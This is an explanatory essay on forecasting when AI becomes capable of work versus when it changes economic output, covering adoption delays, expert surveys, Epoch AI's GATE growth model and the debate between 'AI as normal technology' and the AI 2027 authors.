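# Forecasting when AI can do the work and when the economy changes

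## Writing separate forecasts for capability and for economic effect

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) can be technical, about when an AI system becomes able to do some kind of work, or economic, about when output, employment or growth changes because firms use AI for that work. People often treat a technical forecast as an economic one, although somebody has to build a product, sell it and fit it into an organisation before the economy changes. Technical forecasts are much more common. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, knew of only two concrete forecasts of how an economy would develop with AI strong enough to automate work in general, and noted that most academic estimates of growth from AI assume the technology stays as it is.

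### From a capable model to a change in output

Suppose a model can now read a customer's complaint to an online retailer about a missing parcel, find the rule that applies and write a reply as good as a trained support agent's, for less than the agent's wage. Nothing has changed at the retailer yet. A software company first has to build a product that connects the model to order records and the complaint queue. The retailer's managers then have to choose the product, get their lawyers and security staff to approve it, and pay for it. This decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology is called adoption.

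After buying an AI tool, a firm must integrate it by changing software, permissions, workflows and jobs before it does useful work there. In customer support, for example, someone has to decide whether the software may issue refunds and up to what amount, and someone has to correct the outdated help pages that experienced agents knew to ignore. If this goes well, the team resolves more complaints per hour. Brookings (2026), in a briefing for an international forum on AI, cites a field study in which an AI tool raised support workers' productivity by 15% on average, with larger gains for novices. Integration can also go badly. The same briefing cites a trial in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025.

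For a gain at one retailer to show up in gross domestic product (GDP), many other firms have to make the same changes and then deepen them, a process called diffusion, and the hours saved have to go into something else that people pay for. The gain per worker also has a ceiling. Writing replies is an automatable task, one that AI could do whether or not anyone uses it for that. Persuading a courier over the phone to search a depot may be a bottleneck task, one that AI does not yet do and that limits the gain from automating the tasks around it. If replies take 60% of an agent's hours and phone calls take the other 40%, automating every reply raises output per agent by a factor of at most 1/0.4, or 2.5.

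### Two dates and a delay

The capability date is the date by which an AI system can do a stated kind of work to a stated standard and cost. The impact date is the date by which a stated economic quantity, such as GDP growth or the share of work done by AI, passes a stated level. The delay is the time between them:

impact date = capability date + delay

This is true by definition, so it is useful only if the two dates belong together. If a demanding capability, such as doing all office work, is paired with a low economic threshold, the delay may be negative because weaker systems pushed the economy past the threshold first.

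A forecaster also cannot estimate the two parts in isolation and add them up, because each affects the other. Stronger models may be easier to adopt, because a system that can learn a firm's procedures from its messy documents needs less preparation by the firm. Progress also continues after the capability date, so where it is fast, a firm two years into an installation is installing a much better system than the one it ordered. Adoption affects capability too, since revenue from early products pays for the chips and researchers behind later ones. Influence in both directions tends to pair early capability dates with short delays. If C is the capability date and D is the delay, the variance of the impact date is Var(C) + Var(D) + 2Cov(C, D). If each part has a standard deviation of five years, the standard deviation of the impact date is about 7.1 years when they are independent and 8.7 years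 when their correlation is 0.5. The opposite effect is also possible, because firms and regulators may be less prepared for a capability that comes early.

The dependence matters most for the speed of change. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written at the funder Open Philanthropy, separates the speed at which AI capabilities improve from the speed at which their effects on the world grow, and argues that either could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns could spread the effects of a sudden technical advance over decades. Effects could also grow faster than capabilities if delays shrink as AI improves. Suppose that AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 but takes six years to have its effect, and can do all of them in 2035 but takes only two. The capabilities arrive five years apart, but the effects arrive one year apart, in 2036 and 2037.

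### What a forecast question has to specify

A capability question should specify a task, a standard of success, a limit on cost and how much human help the AI may have. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho, a researcher at the AI trends group Epoch AI, specified most of these for parts of a real job. In February 2026, Ho tried to get AI agents to do three tasks, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each, and then forecast when they would succeed on the first try.

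The first task was to rebuild the interactive website for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of doing this by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by about late 2027. The second was to write a publishable article from supplied data. Ho gave this a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the turn of 2029. The third was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two publishing sites, which takes a person about two hours of dull work. Ho gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. A task counted as done if Ho would want to use the result in practice. The AI had to work alone, except that the article in the second task could go through two rounds of comments.

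This standard is closer to the workplace than that of most benchmarks. Ho contrasts it with GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, on which models matched industry experts while AI's economic effects remained muted. But the judgement is based on one person's short trial, and Ho grants that heavier users may get more out of the same systems. The forecasts also set no limit on cost, and a very slow success would count for the third task, so an agent could pass before it was worth paying for.

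Ho does not expect to lose the job when AI can do all three tasks, because they are only part of it and the rest would expand. For example, if AI wrote better questions for Epoch AI's podcast, the scarce skill would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Ho expects AI to take over large parts of the present work between 2027 and 2029, and the job itself to last a few years longer. Ho's capability forecasts also take economic incentives into account. Ho expects laboratories to favour coding over writing, partly because the United States has around 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at about $70,000.

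Under Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if the engineering and workflow adjustments needed to use it in practice would be profitable and organisations could make them within one year if they treated them as a priority. If the support software at the retailer needed three years of reorganisation, AI could not yet readily do the work, however good its replies. The definition does not require anyone to make the adjustments, so it still gives a date for capability. That date comes later than the first good demonstration, which shortens the delay between capability and economic effect by the same amount.

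Davidson calculates percentages of cognitive tasks, such as 20% or 100%, by weighting each task by the share of all earnings in 2020 that people received for doing it. An AI that can perform a task can fully automate it only if there is enough computing power to replace every worker who does it. An AI that can do half of all cognitive work automates very little if the available chips can run only one copy. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, by Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, rates each task separately for cognitive complexity, difficulty of deployment and regulatory restriction. Renewing a prescription might rate low on the first two and high on the third. Separate ratings let a forecaster see which obstacle is delaying the impact date.

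An impact question needs a quantity, a threshold and a data source, which "When will AI transform the economy?" lacks. A question that includes them is "In what year will real US GDP first be more than 5% higher than a year earlier, according to the official national accounts?", though a rebound from a recession could push growth past 5% even if AI contributed nothing. Davidson measures the time from 5% to 20% annual growth in world output, excluding growth that is only recovery from a war or disaster. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Some of the literature is about explosive growth, meaning growth in world output above 30% a year, and a forecaster can expect large effects from AI without expecting growth ever to be that fast.

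### A gap that is not a delay

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how easily a question's wording can mislead. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It gave a 50% chance by 2116 of "full automation of labor", reached when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

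Both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so both dates are capability forecasts, and the 69 years between them don't estimate how long the economy takes to absorb AI. The dates should be close together, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes a similar pattern in the 2016 survey, which gave full automation an even chance only after 122 years, far later than high-level machine intelligence.

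Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured physical work for one question but not the other. Some may have ignored the instruction and answered about adoption, in which case part of the gap is a delay between capability and adoption, though nobody can say how much. To measure the delay, a survey would have to ask the same people about the same work twice, once about what AI could do and once about what firms would be using it for.

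Smaller changes in wording also change the forecast dates. Respondents who gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's two studies

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects forecasts from experts and from "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), published both kinds of forecast in 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the capability dates, from a panel survey in April and May. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more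 than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. With that chance included, the probability of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which rough interpolation puts in the later 2050s. The definition requires AGI to be "commercially available", which excludes a system that a laboratory keeps to itself, but its cost limit allows a system priced at five times the cost of a worker, which few firms would buy merely to save wages. On a narrower question about software, progress was faster than the panel expected. Experts' median forecast for the end of 2026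 was that AI would manage, with 80% success, tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Strictly, the AGI question was about when most members of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Wording like this is easy to misreport, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes an earlier case on the same panel. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress, but its report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of a divided panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if they think "rapid" has almost no chance of getting the most votes. The institute corrected the text.

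The economic forecasts come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the institute with academic co-authors and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents first made unconditional forecasts of economic quantities, based on everything they believed about AI and the rest of the world. They then forecast the same quantities under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and gave each scenario a probability. The scenarios described capabilities and explicitly left out adoption. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as humans do today.

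The medians for annual growth of real US GDP in Karger and colleagues were:

| Group | 2025–29, unconditional | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, unconditional | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

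On average, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% probability, including 14% for rapid progress, yet the median economist expected economic growth to stay close to its recent rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study (2026), the main reasons economists gave included slow and uneven diffusion of AI, an ageing population, trade conflict, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

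The later columns are more informative about the delay, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 and the 2025–29 period ends before the rapid scenario has fully arrived. By 2045–49 firms would have had about fifteen years to use such systems, yet the median economist still expected growth of only 3.5%. That could mean the economists expected a very long delay, or that they believed growth would never rise much further. Growth rates for two periods can't distinguish these explanations. Asking for the year in which growth would first pass 5% would have been a better test. The results also call for some caution because only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey, although reweighting the economists to resemble those invited changed little.

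Each respondent answered under several scenarios, so Karger and colleagues could also separate disagreement about how soon highly capable AI would come from disagreement about its economic effects. The economists disagreed much more about the effects. This suggests that better capability forecasts alone would leave most of their disagreement about growth unresolved.

### Which decisions need which date

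Someone preparing for dangerous capabilities needs a forecast of when AI systems will have them, including systems not yet on sale. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is a threat as soon as one hostile group can use it. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist, so GDP is a poor early warning.

AI research inside a laboratory is a special case because the developer is also the adopter, so the delay between capability and use can be very short. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. This could happen without any other firm adopting AI. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson guessed that by the time AI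 can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it might already do 40% or 50% of those in AI research and development. If that is roughly right, AI could be speeding up its own development while national statistics show little. The effects of that acceleration are a separate forecasting question, on which METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of only 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters.

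Tax and labour policy depend more on the impact date. Income tax receipts fall when wages or employment fall, and a model that could do a clerk's work changes neither while the clerk is still employed. The size of the effect also matters. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected a retraining programme to add one percentage point to labour force participation in 2030 under rapid progress, and about half as much in their unconditional forecasts. If a government retrains support agents as soon as a model can answer complaints, it may move them out of jobs that would have lasted for years, but if it waits for employment figures to fall, it will start too late, since new programmes take time to legislate and staff. If that takes three years, the government has to begin three years before the impact date, or earlier if being late would do more harm than being early.

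## How Epoch AI's GATE model gets from capability to output

One way to estimate an impact date is to simulate the whole process, from spending on chips to growth in output. Epoch AI released a model that does this, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), in March 2025. The technical paper *GATE* (2025) sets out its equations. Ege Erdil started the project and built the early prototype, and Tamay Besiroglu coordinated it. Epoch AI warns in the documentation that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

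### From investment to digital workers

In each simulated year, the world spends part of its output on AI chips and on research into better chips and algorithms. Together these determine effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations that AI hardware can perform in a year, adjusted for software quality. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half as many operations, effective compute doubles. Better software benefits every chip in use, but a better chip design benefits only chips bought afterwards. Research yields less as hardware and software approach their limits. The stock of chips loses about 30% a year to failure and obsolescence.

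Some of the effective compute goes into training, which determines the tasks AI can do. GATE arranges all tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest and starts in 2025 with 10% of them automated. The automatable share f then rises with the logarithm of C, which is training compute plus an allowance for letting a trained model work longer on hard tasks:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

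Here C₀ is the compute at which AI starts to take on new tasks, and C₁ is the compute at which it can do every task. The default for C₁ is 10^36.5 operations, compared with about 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run at the start of 2025. The default settings give a C₀ of roughly 10^30.6, and each tenfold increase in compute beyond that lets AI do about another 15% of all tasks. These numbers are very uncertain. The default for C₁ comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and users can set it anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

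The rest of the effective compute runs the trained systems. GATE measures their work in "digital workers", each equal to one human worker on the same task. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute devoted to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. By default, matching one person for a year takes at least 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. GATE starts with 10^28 operations a year for running AI. That would be enough for ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if a system existed that could do it. People may therefore keep doing a newly automatable task until there are more chips.

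### How digital workers raise output

On an automatable task, human and digital workers are interchangeable, so GATE adds them together. It then combines all tasks into a single quantity of labour:

L = [∫ lᵢ^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

where lᵢ is the number of workers, human and digital, on task i. The parameter ρ determines how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Its default of −0.65 makes tasks complements, so bottleneck tasks limit the gain. A retailer with a million digital workers writing replies still needs someone to phone the courier. Output Y depends on this labour and on capital K, such as machines and buildings:

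Y = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

The value 0.65 appears in both formulas by coincidence. The general level of technology, A, stays constant because the model leaves out every invention except better AI.

An imaginary "social planner" divides output between consumption and investment in chips, research and other capital, aiming to make a typical household as well off as possible over the long run. Higher output allows more investment in compute, which automates more tasks and raises output again.

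Bottleneck tasks slow this loop, and so do adjustment costs, which make fast expansion expensive. Adding 10% to the stock of ordinary capital in a year costs 5% more than adding it gradually, and doubling the stock in a year costs 50% more. The cost of adding AI chips climbs more steeply, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build. Users can switch on three more frictions:

- **Labour friction:** people whose task AI takes over stop working instead of moving to other tasks.
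- **Investor uncertainty:** the planner thinks automation might stall at some share of tasks, and invests less until progress rules that out.
- **R&D wedge:** the planner acts on only part of the return to research, much as a company ignores benefits that go to competitors who copy its discoveries.

None of these frictions represents adoption. When chips are slow to build, AI systems also become capable later, so the capability date and the impact date both move back. The delay between them grows only if there are too few chips to run the systems, or too little other capital for the digital workers to use. The planner never has to wait for a product to be developed or a contract to pass legal review. The model therefore separates capability from deployment only in part, since humans may keep doing an automatable task because compute is short, but not because adoption is slow. Potlogea and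 Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, acknowledge the criticism that GATE does not explicitly model diffusion.

### What slow adoption would do to the result

A simple calculation with GATE's formulas illustrates how much this omission could matter. It ignores the 10% of tasks that GATE treats as automated at the start. Suppose that workers are spread evenly over all tasks, AI becomes able to do half of the tasks, and digital labour is unlimited. Let s be the share of all tasks that firms actually hand to AI. If displaced workers do not move to other tasks, L rises by a factor of at most (1 − s)^(1/ρ). When firms hand over every automatable task, s is 0.5 and the maximum factor is 2.9. If the displaced workers do move, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and the maximum doubles to 5.8.

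The last column of the table gives the ceiling on output before anyone adds machines or buildings. If firms automate only a fifth of the tasks they could, s is 0.1 and the ceilings fall to 1.18 and 1.31.

| Share of automatable tasks handed to AI | Labour, workers stay put | Labour, workers move | Output, workers move, capital fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Half | 1.56 | 2.08 | 1.61 |
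| Four fifths | 2.19 | 3.66 | 2.32 |
| All | 2.90 | 5.81 | 3.14 |

If capital later grows in step with output, output rises by the full labour factor. AI is equally capable in every row, so a model that goes straight from the automatable share to output would always give the bottom row's result. When workers move, giving AI the last fifth of the automatable tasks raises the ceiling on labour by more than giving it the first half. A few slow industries could therefore hold back a large part of the gain.

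### Simulated growth and investment

In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho reported that GATE's default settings produce 23% growth in world output in 2027, a forecast they considered "extremely unlikely" to be correct. They were more interested in how little automation the model needs for fast growth. In GATE, growth may exceed 20% a year with 30% of tasks automated, though explosive growth takes 50% to 70%. Their footnote defines full automation as AI being able to do every task, whether or not it does them all, so these percentages refer to the tasks AI can do.

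The formulas above help explain such high growth. If the automated share rises from 10% to 30%, with unlimited digital labour and workers free to move, the ceiling on L increases by a factor of about 1.9. That allows output to rise by about half even with no new capital. Spread over two or three years, this is growth of roughly 15% to 23% a year, but if firms took twenty years to automate the same tasks, it would add only about 2% a year.

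With all three optional frictions switched on, growth is 12% a year when 40% of tasks are automated, similar to the peak rates of East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. But Potlogea and Ho's test does not cover slow adoption, so it cannot show that growth would still be fast if adoption were slow.

GATE also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 24% of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was $500 billion. The planner invests so much because the world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Adding the R&D wedge and investor uncertainty lowers the figure only to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho do not know what explains most of the gap between the model's figure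 and actual investment. They mention possible errors in the model and fear of future barriers to adoption, but take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

A long delay between capability and revenue would help explain the gap. At a discount rate of 10% a year, income delayed by ten years is worth only 39% as much today, so investors who expect slow adoption would rationally spend far less than the planner. The gap also undermines the 2027 forecast, because the forecast relies on compute bought with simulated spending that did not happen. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the team's announcement, had already pointed out another problem, which is that the model assumes AI without a body can replace people at every task, when many tasks would also need robots.

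### Objections from economists and AI researchers

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, recommended publication but objected to keeping ρ constant. An AI system that does routine work for an experienced employee makes that employee more valuable, but a later system may supervise or replace them. Golub also wanted more discussion of new tasks that AI creates, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. If such tasks kept appearing and needed people, bottlenecks would remain after AI could do all of today's work.

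In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the model was too cautious because its assumptions amount to ignoring AI that works faster or better than any human, which might speed up research and the building of chip factories. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his own median expectation.

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast about GATE, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. Both thought scaling alone was likely to produce very powerful AI, but they doubted it could be turned into GDP within two years, because housing is hard to expand, new drugs need clinical trials and robots have to be built. Fradkin added that companies often spend years reorganising around a new technology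 before their output rises, so work they are doing now might raise growth five or ten years later. They also criticised GATE's single value of ρ, which makes trimming hedges and driving buses exactly as substitutable as any other pair of tasks.

Benzell also tried the most pessimistic settings the website allowed and still got 10% growth in 2030. This is a more serious problem than an implausible default, because a forecaster who expects a long delay cannot enter one.

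Potlogea and Ho reply that no single model can include every bottleneck, and that adding more to moderate the results raises the question of whether they are "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome." They also point out that the model omits some things that would speed up growth, such as technological progress outside AI. Their reply is a good argument against adding frictions until growth looks familiar, but a much weaker one against modelling adoption, because a modeller can use data on firms to estimate how quickly they take up AI, without looking at how the estimate affects growth. Leaving adoption out also amounts to a strong assumption that it takes no time.

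### Erdil and Besiroglu's own dates

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves expect full automation much later than GATE's default growth figures might suggest. By April 2025 they had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, an interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked them when AI could replace a remote worker. Erdil expected an AI that can do literally everything a remote worker does around 2045. Besiroglu expected it five years or 20% sooner.

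They put the date so late mainly because AI still lacked some of the necessary capabilities. Besiroglu argued that AI had gained a major new ability, such as playing complex games or using language, about once every three years, or once for every thousandfold increase in training compute. To do all of a remote worker's job, AI might need several more, including staying coherent over long projects and acting independently. But compute could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before it took up a large share of world output. At the old rate, that growth would yield about one more major ability.

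As an example of the missing abilities, Erdil cited an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude played a Pokémon game. Claude could probably have told a player how to get out of a cave called Mount Moon, yet it got stuck there for 48 hours. Patel objected that the length of the tasks AI could complete on METR's tests was doubling every seven months. Erdil replied that those tasks are compact and clearly scored, unlike real research. METR's May 2026 result makes a date as late as 2045 harder to defend, but it leaves Erdil's point about messier work unresolved.

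A month before the interview, in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) had given at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. That is compatible with a central date of 2045. The essay criticises forecasts that assume AI's abilities will not improve. Erdil's main example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise output by only about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect tasks that account for 20% of US wages, automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those, and productivity on them would rise by about 18%. Multiplying these three percentages gives 0.8%.

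Erdil objects that the 20% will grow as AI gains new abilities, and GATE lets that share grow. But Acemoglu's calculation has an explicit step between what AI can do and what is worth automating, while GATE has only the cost of compute and capital. Neither includes the time firms take to act.

Once AI can fully substitute for workers, Erdil and Besiroglu expect growth of about 30% a year. Besiroglu argues that a leading AI chip costs about $30,000 and performs roughly as many operations per second as the human brain does by some estimates. If it ran software as good as the brain's, it could earn a US wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself within a year, so the economy might double in about a year. This assumes that wages don't fall as digital workers multiply, and that there is work for each chip as soon as it is installed.

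When Patel asked whether deployment would take time, Erdil answered that companies already know how to take on new people, who may need six months to become productive even in a difficult job. Erdil said AI workers could start in much the same way, but granted that companies must rearrange their work to benefit from current systems, and that this may be why growth has been slow. The short delay therefore depends on a demanding definition of capability, under which the AI does much of the integration work itself. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument is no reason to expect a short delay for less capable AI.

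Erdil took regulation more seriously than any other objection to explosive growth. Erdil thought it reasonable to put a 10% to 20% chance on governments coordinating well enough to prevent it, and expected some countries to deploy AI much faster than others.

Six months is also an estimate for one firm taking on a new worker, and a whole economy may need much longer. In the same interview, Erdil gave the example of Edison's light bulb. American homes had no electricity when Edison had a working bulb, so someone had to build power plants and run lines to the houses before people could use it.

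## Why the delay might last decades or only a few years

GATE has no step for adoption, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect fully capable AI workers to settle in about as fast as new employees do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a far longer delay. They predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI would transform the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did, even if AI methods improve very fast. They call AI "normal" because they think its effects will depend on the same slow human and institutional changes as those of earlier technologies.

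### Four stages between a method and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products that people and firms can then adopt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and a later stage of adaptation, when organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own obstacles and needs its own measure of progress:

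| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Unreliability, and the last steps from model to product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
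| Adaptation | Software personalised for each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A high benchmark score is evidence only about invention. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions. The tasks where AI would change the profession most, such as preparing legal filings, are also the hardest to test because they have no single correct answer.

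Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly wherever errors have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex methods can fail in ways that developers don't notice. The medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

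Reliability also lags behind capability. Developers of self-driving cars needed data from real roads to improve the cars, but could send them onto harder roads only as the cars became safer. This cycle took more than two decades. Small error rates matter even in less dangerous work if a job has many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes only 82% of jobs without a mistake.

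If the capability standard includes reliability in real conditions, some of the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect come before the capability date and so are not part of the delay. A sepsis tool that misses most cases does not meet that standard, and neither does a car that is unsafe on public roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the way organisations hold knowledge can prolong the delay. Employees know a great deal that nobody has written down, so AI developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm, and privacy rules limit what firms can share with them. Laws and institutions can take even longer to change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up from September 2025, they point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI often speeds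 up steps that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or other outside constraints hold up the slow ones.

Some of the adaptation would change the products themselves. An article from the publisher O'Reilly describes a future in which developers generate software on the spot for a particular team, instead of selling every client the same package. It puts this decades away, largely regardless of how fast AI improves.

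### Electrification as a guide to the length of the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor base their estimate of a decades-long delay on history. Their main example is the economic historian Paul David's account of the electrification of factories. Edison opened the first central generating station in 1882, but electric power made little difference to productivity statistics for nearly 40 years afterward.

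A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned shafts throughout the building, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners who just replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of production. Firms had to redesign their factories, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. They could find out what worked only by experiment.

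AI software needs much less new building and equipment than electrification did. An office that wants to use it already has computers and an internet connection, though it also requires new data centres. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) lists existing digital infrastructure among the reasons AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. The 40-year count for electricity also starts before electricity could run factories well. Edison's station mainly supplied lighting, and cheap power and good factory motors came later. Counting from when electric motors could drive a factory at a competitive cost would give a shorter delay.

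The comparison holds much better for the need to reorganise. The retailer in the earlier example can buy support software in an afternoon, but it still has to decide who may approve refunds and what the support agents will do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access to new AI products has removed one obstacle, but they think this has sped up diffusion only slightly, because habits and organisations change no faster than before. The comparison is closer for physical work, since a warehouse that adds robots may need a new layout too.

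The economist Paul Krugman calls electrification a good example, because studying it helped economists predict the delayed payoff from information technology. But he would give equal weight to two other episodes. The productivity boom after the Second World War came without radical new technologies, and the boom from information technology in the 1990s and 2000s ended disappointingly early. Since that boom was short-lived despite the long delay before it, a forecaster who correctly predicts the date of AI's impact may still be wrong about its size.

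### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. The group's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they looked at the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital buys a sepsis tool only after long meetings, technical work and staff training, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

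The group also argues that slow adoption in most of the economy matters little, because the most important adopters are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories face little regulation and already use their own latest models. If AI makes their research much faster, the resulting systems could help overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. The group also notes that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars may only reflect how inefficiently the cars learned from data. An AI that needed fewer examples would go through the cycle of testing and improvement faster.

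In their September guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered the claim that AI is being adopted rapidly by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". They judged adoption by how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

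The 76% and 12% figures come from different surveys, and neither measures how often AI changed a patient's treatment. Individual doctors' use of AI is good evidence that adoption can bypass management, but it only weakly supports the claim that hospitals treat more patients with the same staff.

In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to spread fairly gradually before strong AGI exists, as industries become convinced that AI is reliable enough and build new workflows around it. They also agree that AI would not be a normal technology if firms deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

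They therefore disagree mostly about how soon anyone can build such a system. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They do not think a laboratory could develop strong AGI by itself, because the system would have to learn from its use in the world, which takes time. If they are right, some diffusion has to happen before the capability date, so a forecaster can't simply add a delay to a date for strong AGI.

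Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as a causal framework that holds no matter how fast AI capabilities improve, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. This makes the thesis hard to test against news about AI models. They accept that it might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems design better AI systems. They planned to finish a book-length version in late 2026 and publish it in 2027.

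### Human-level AI as a skilled immigrant

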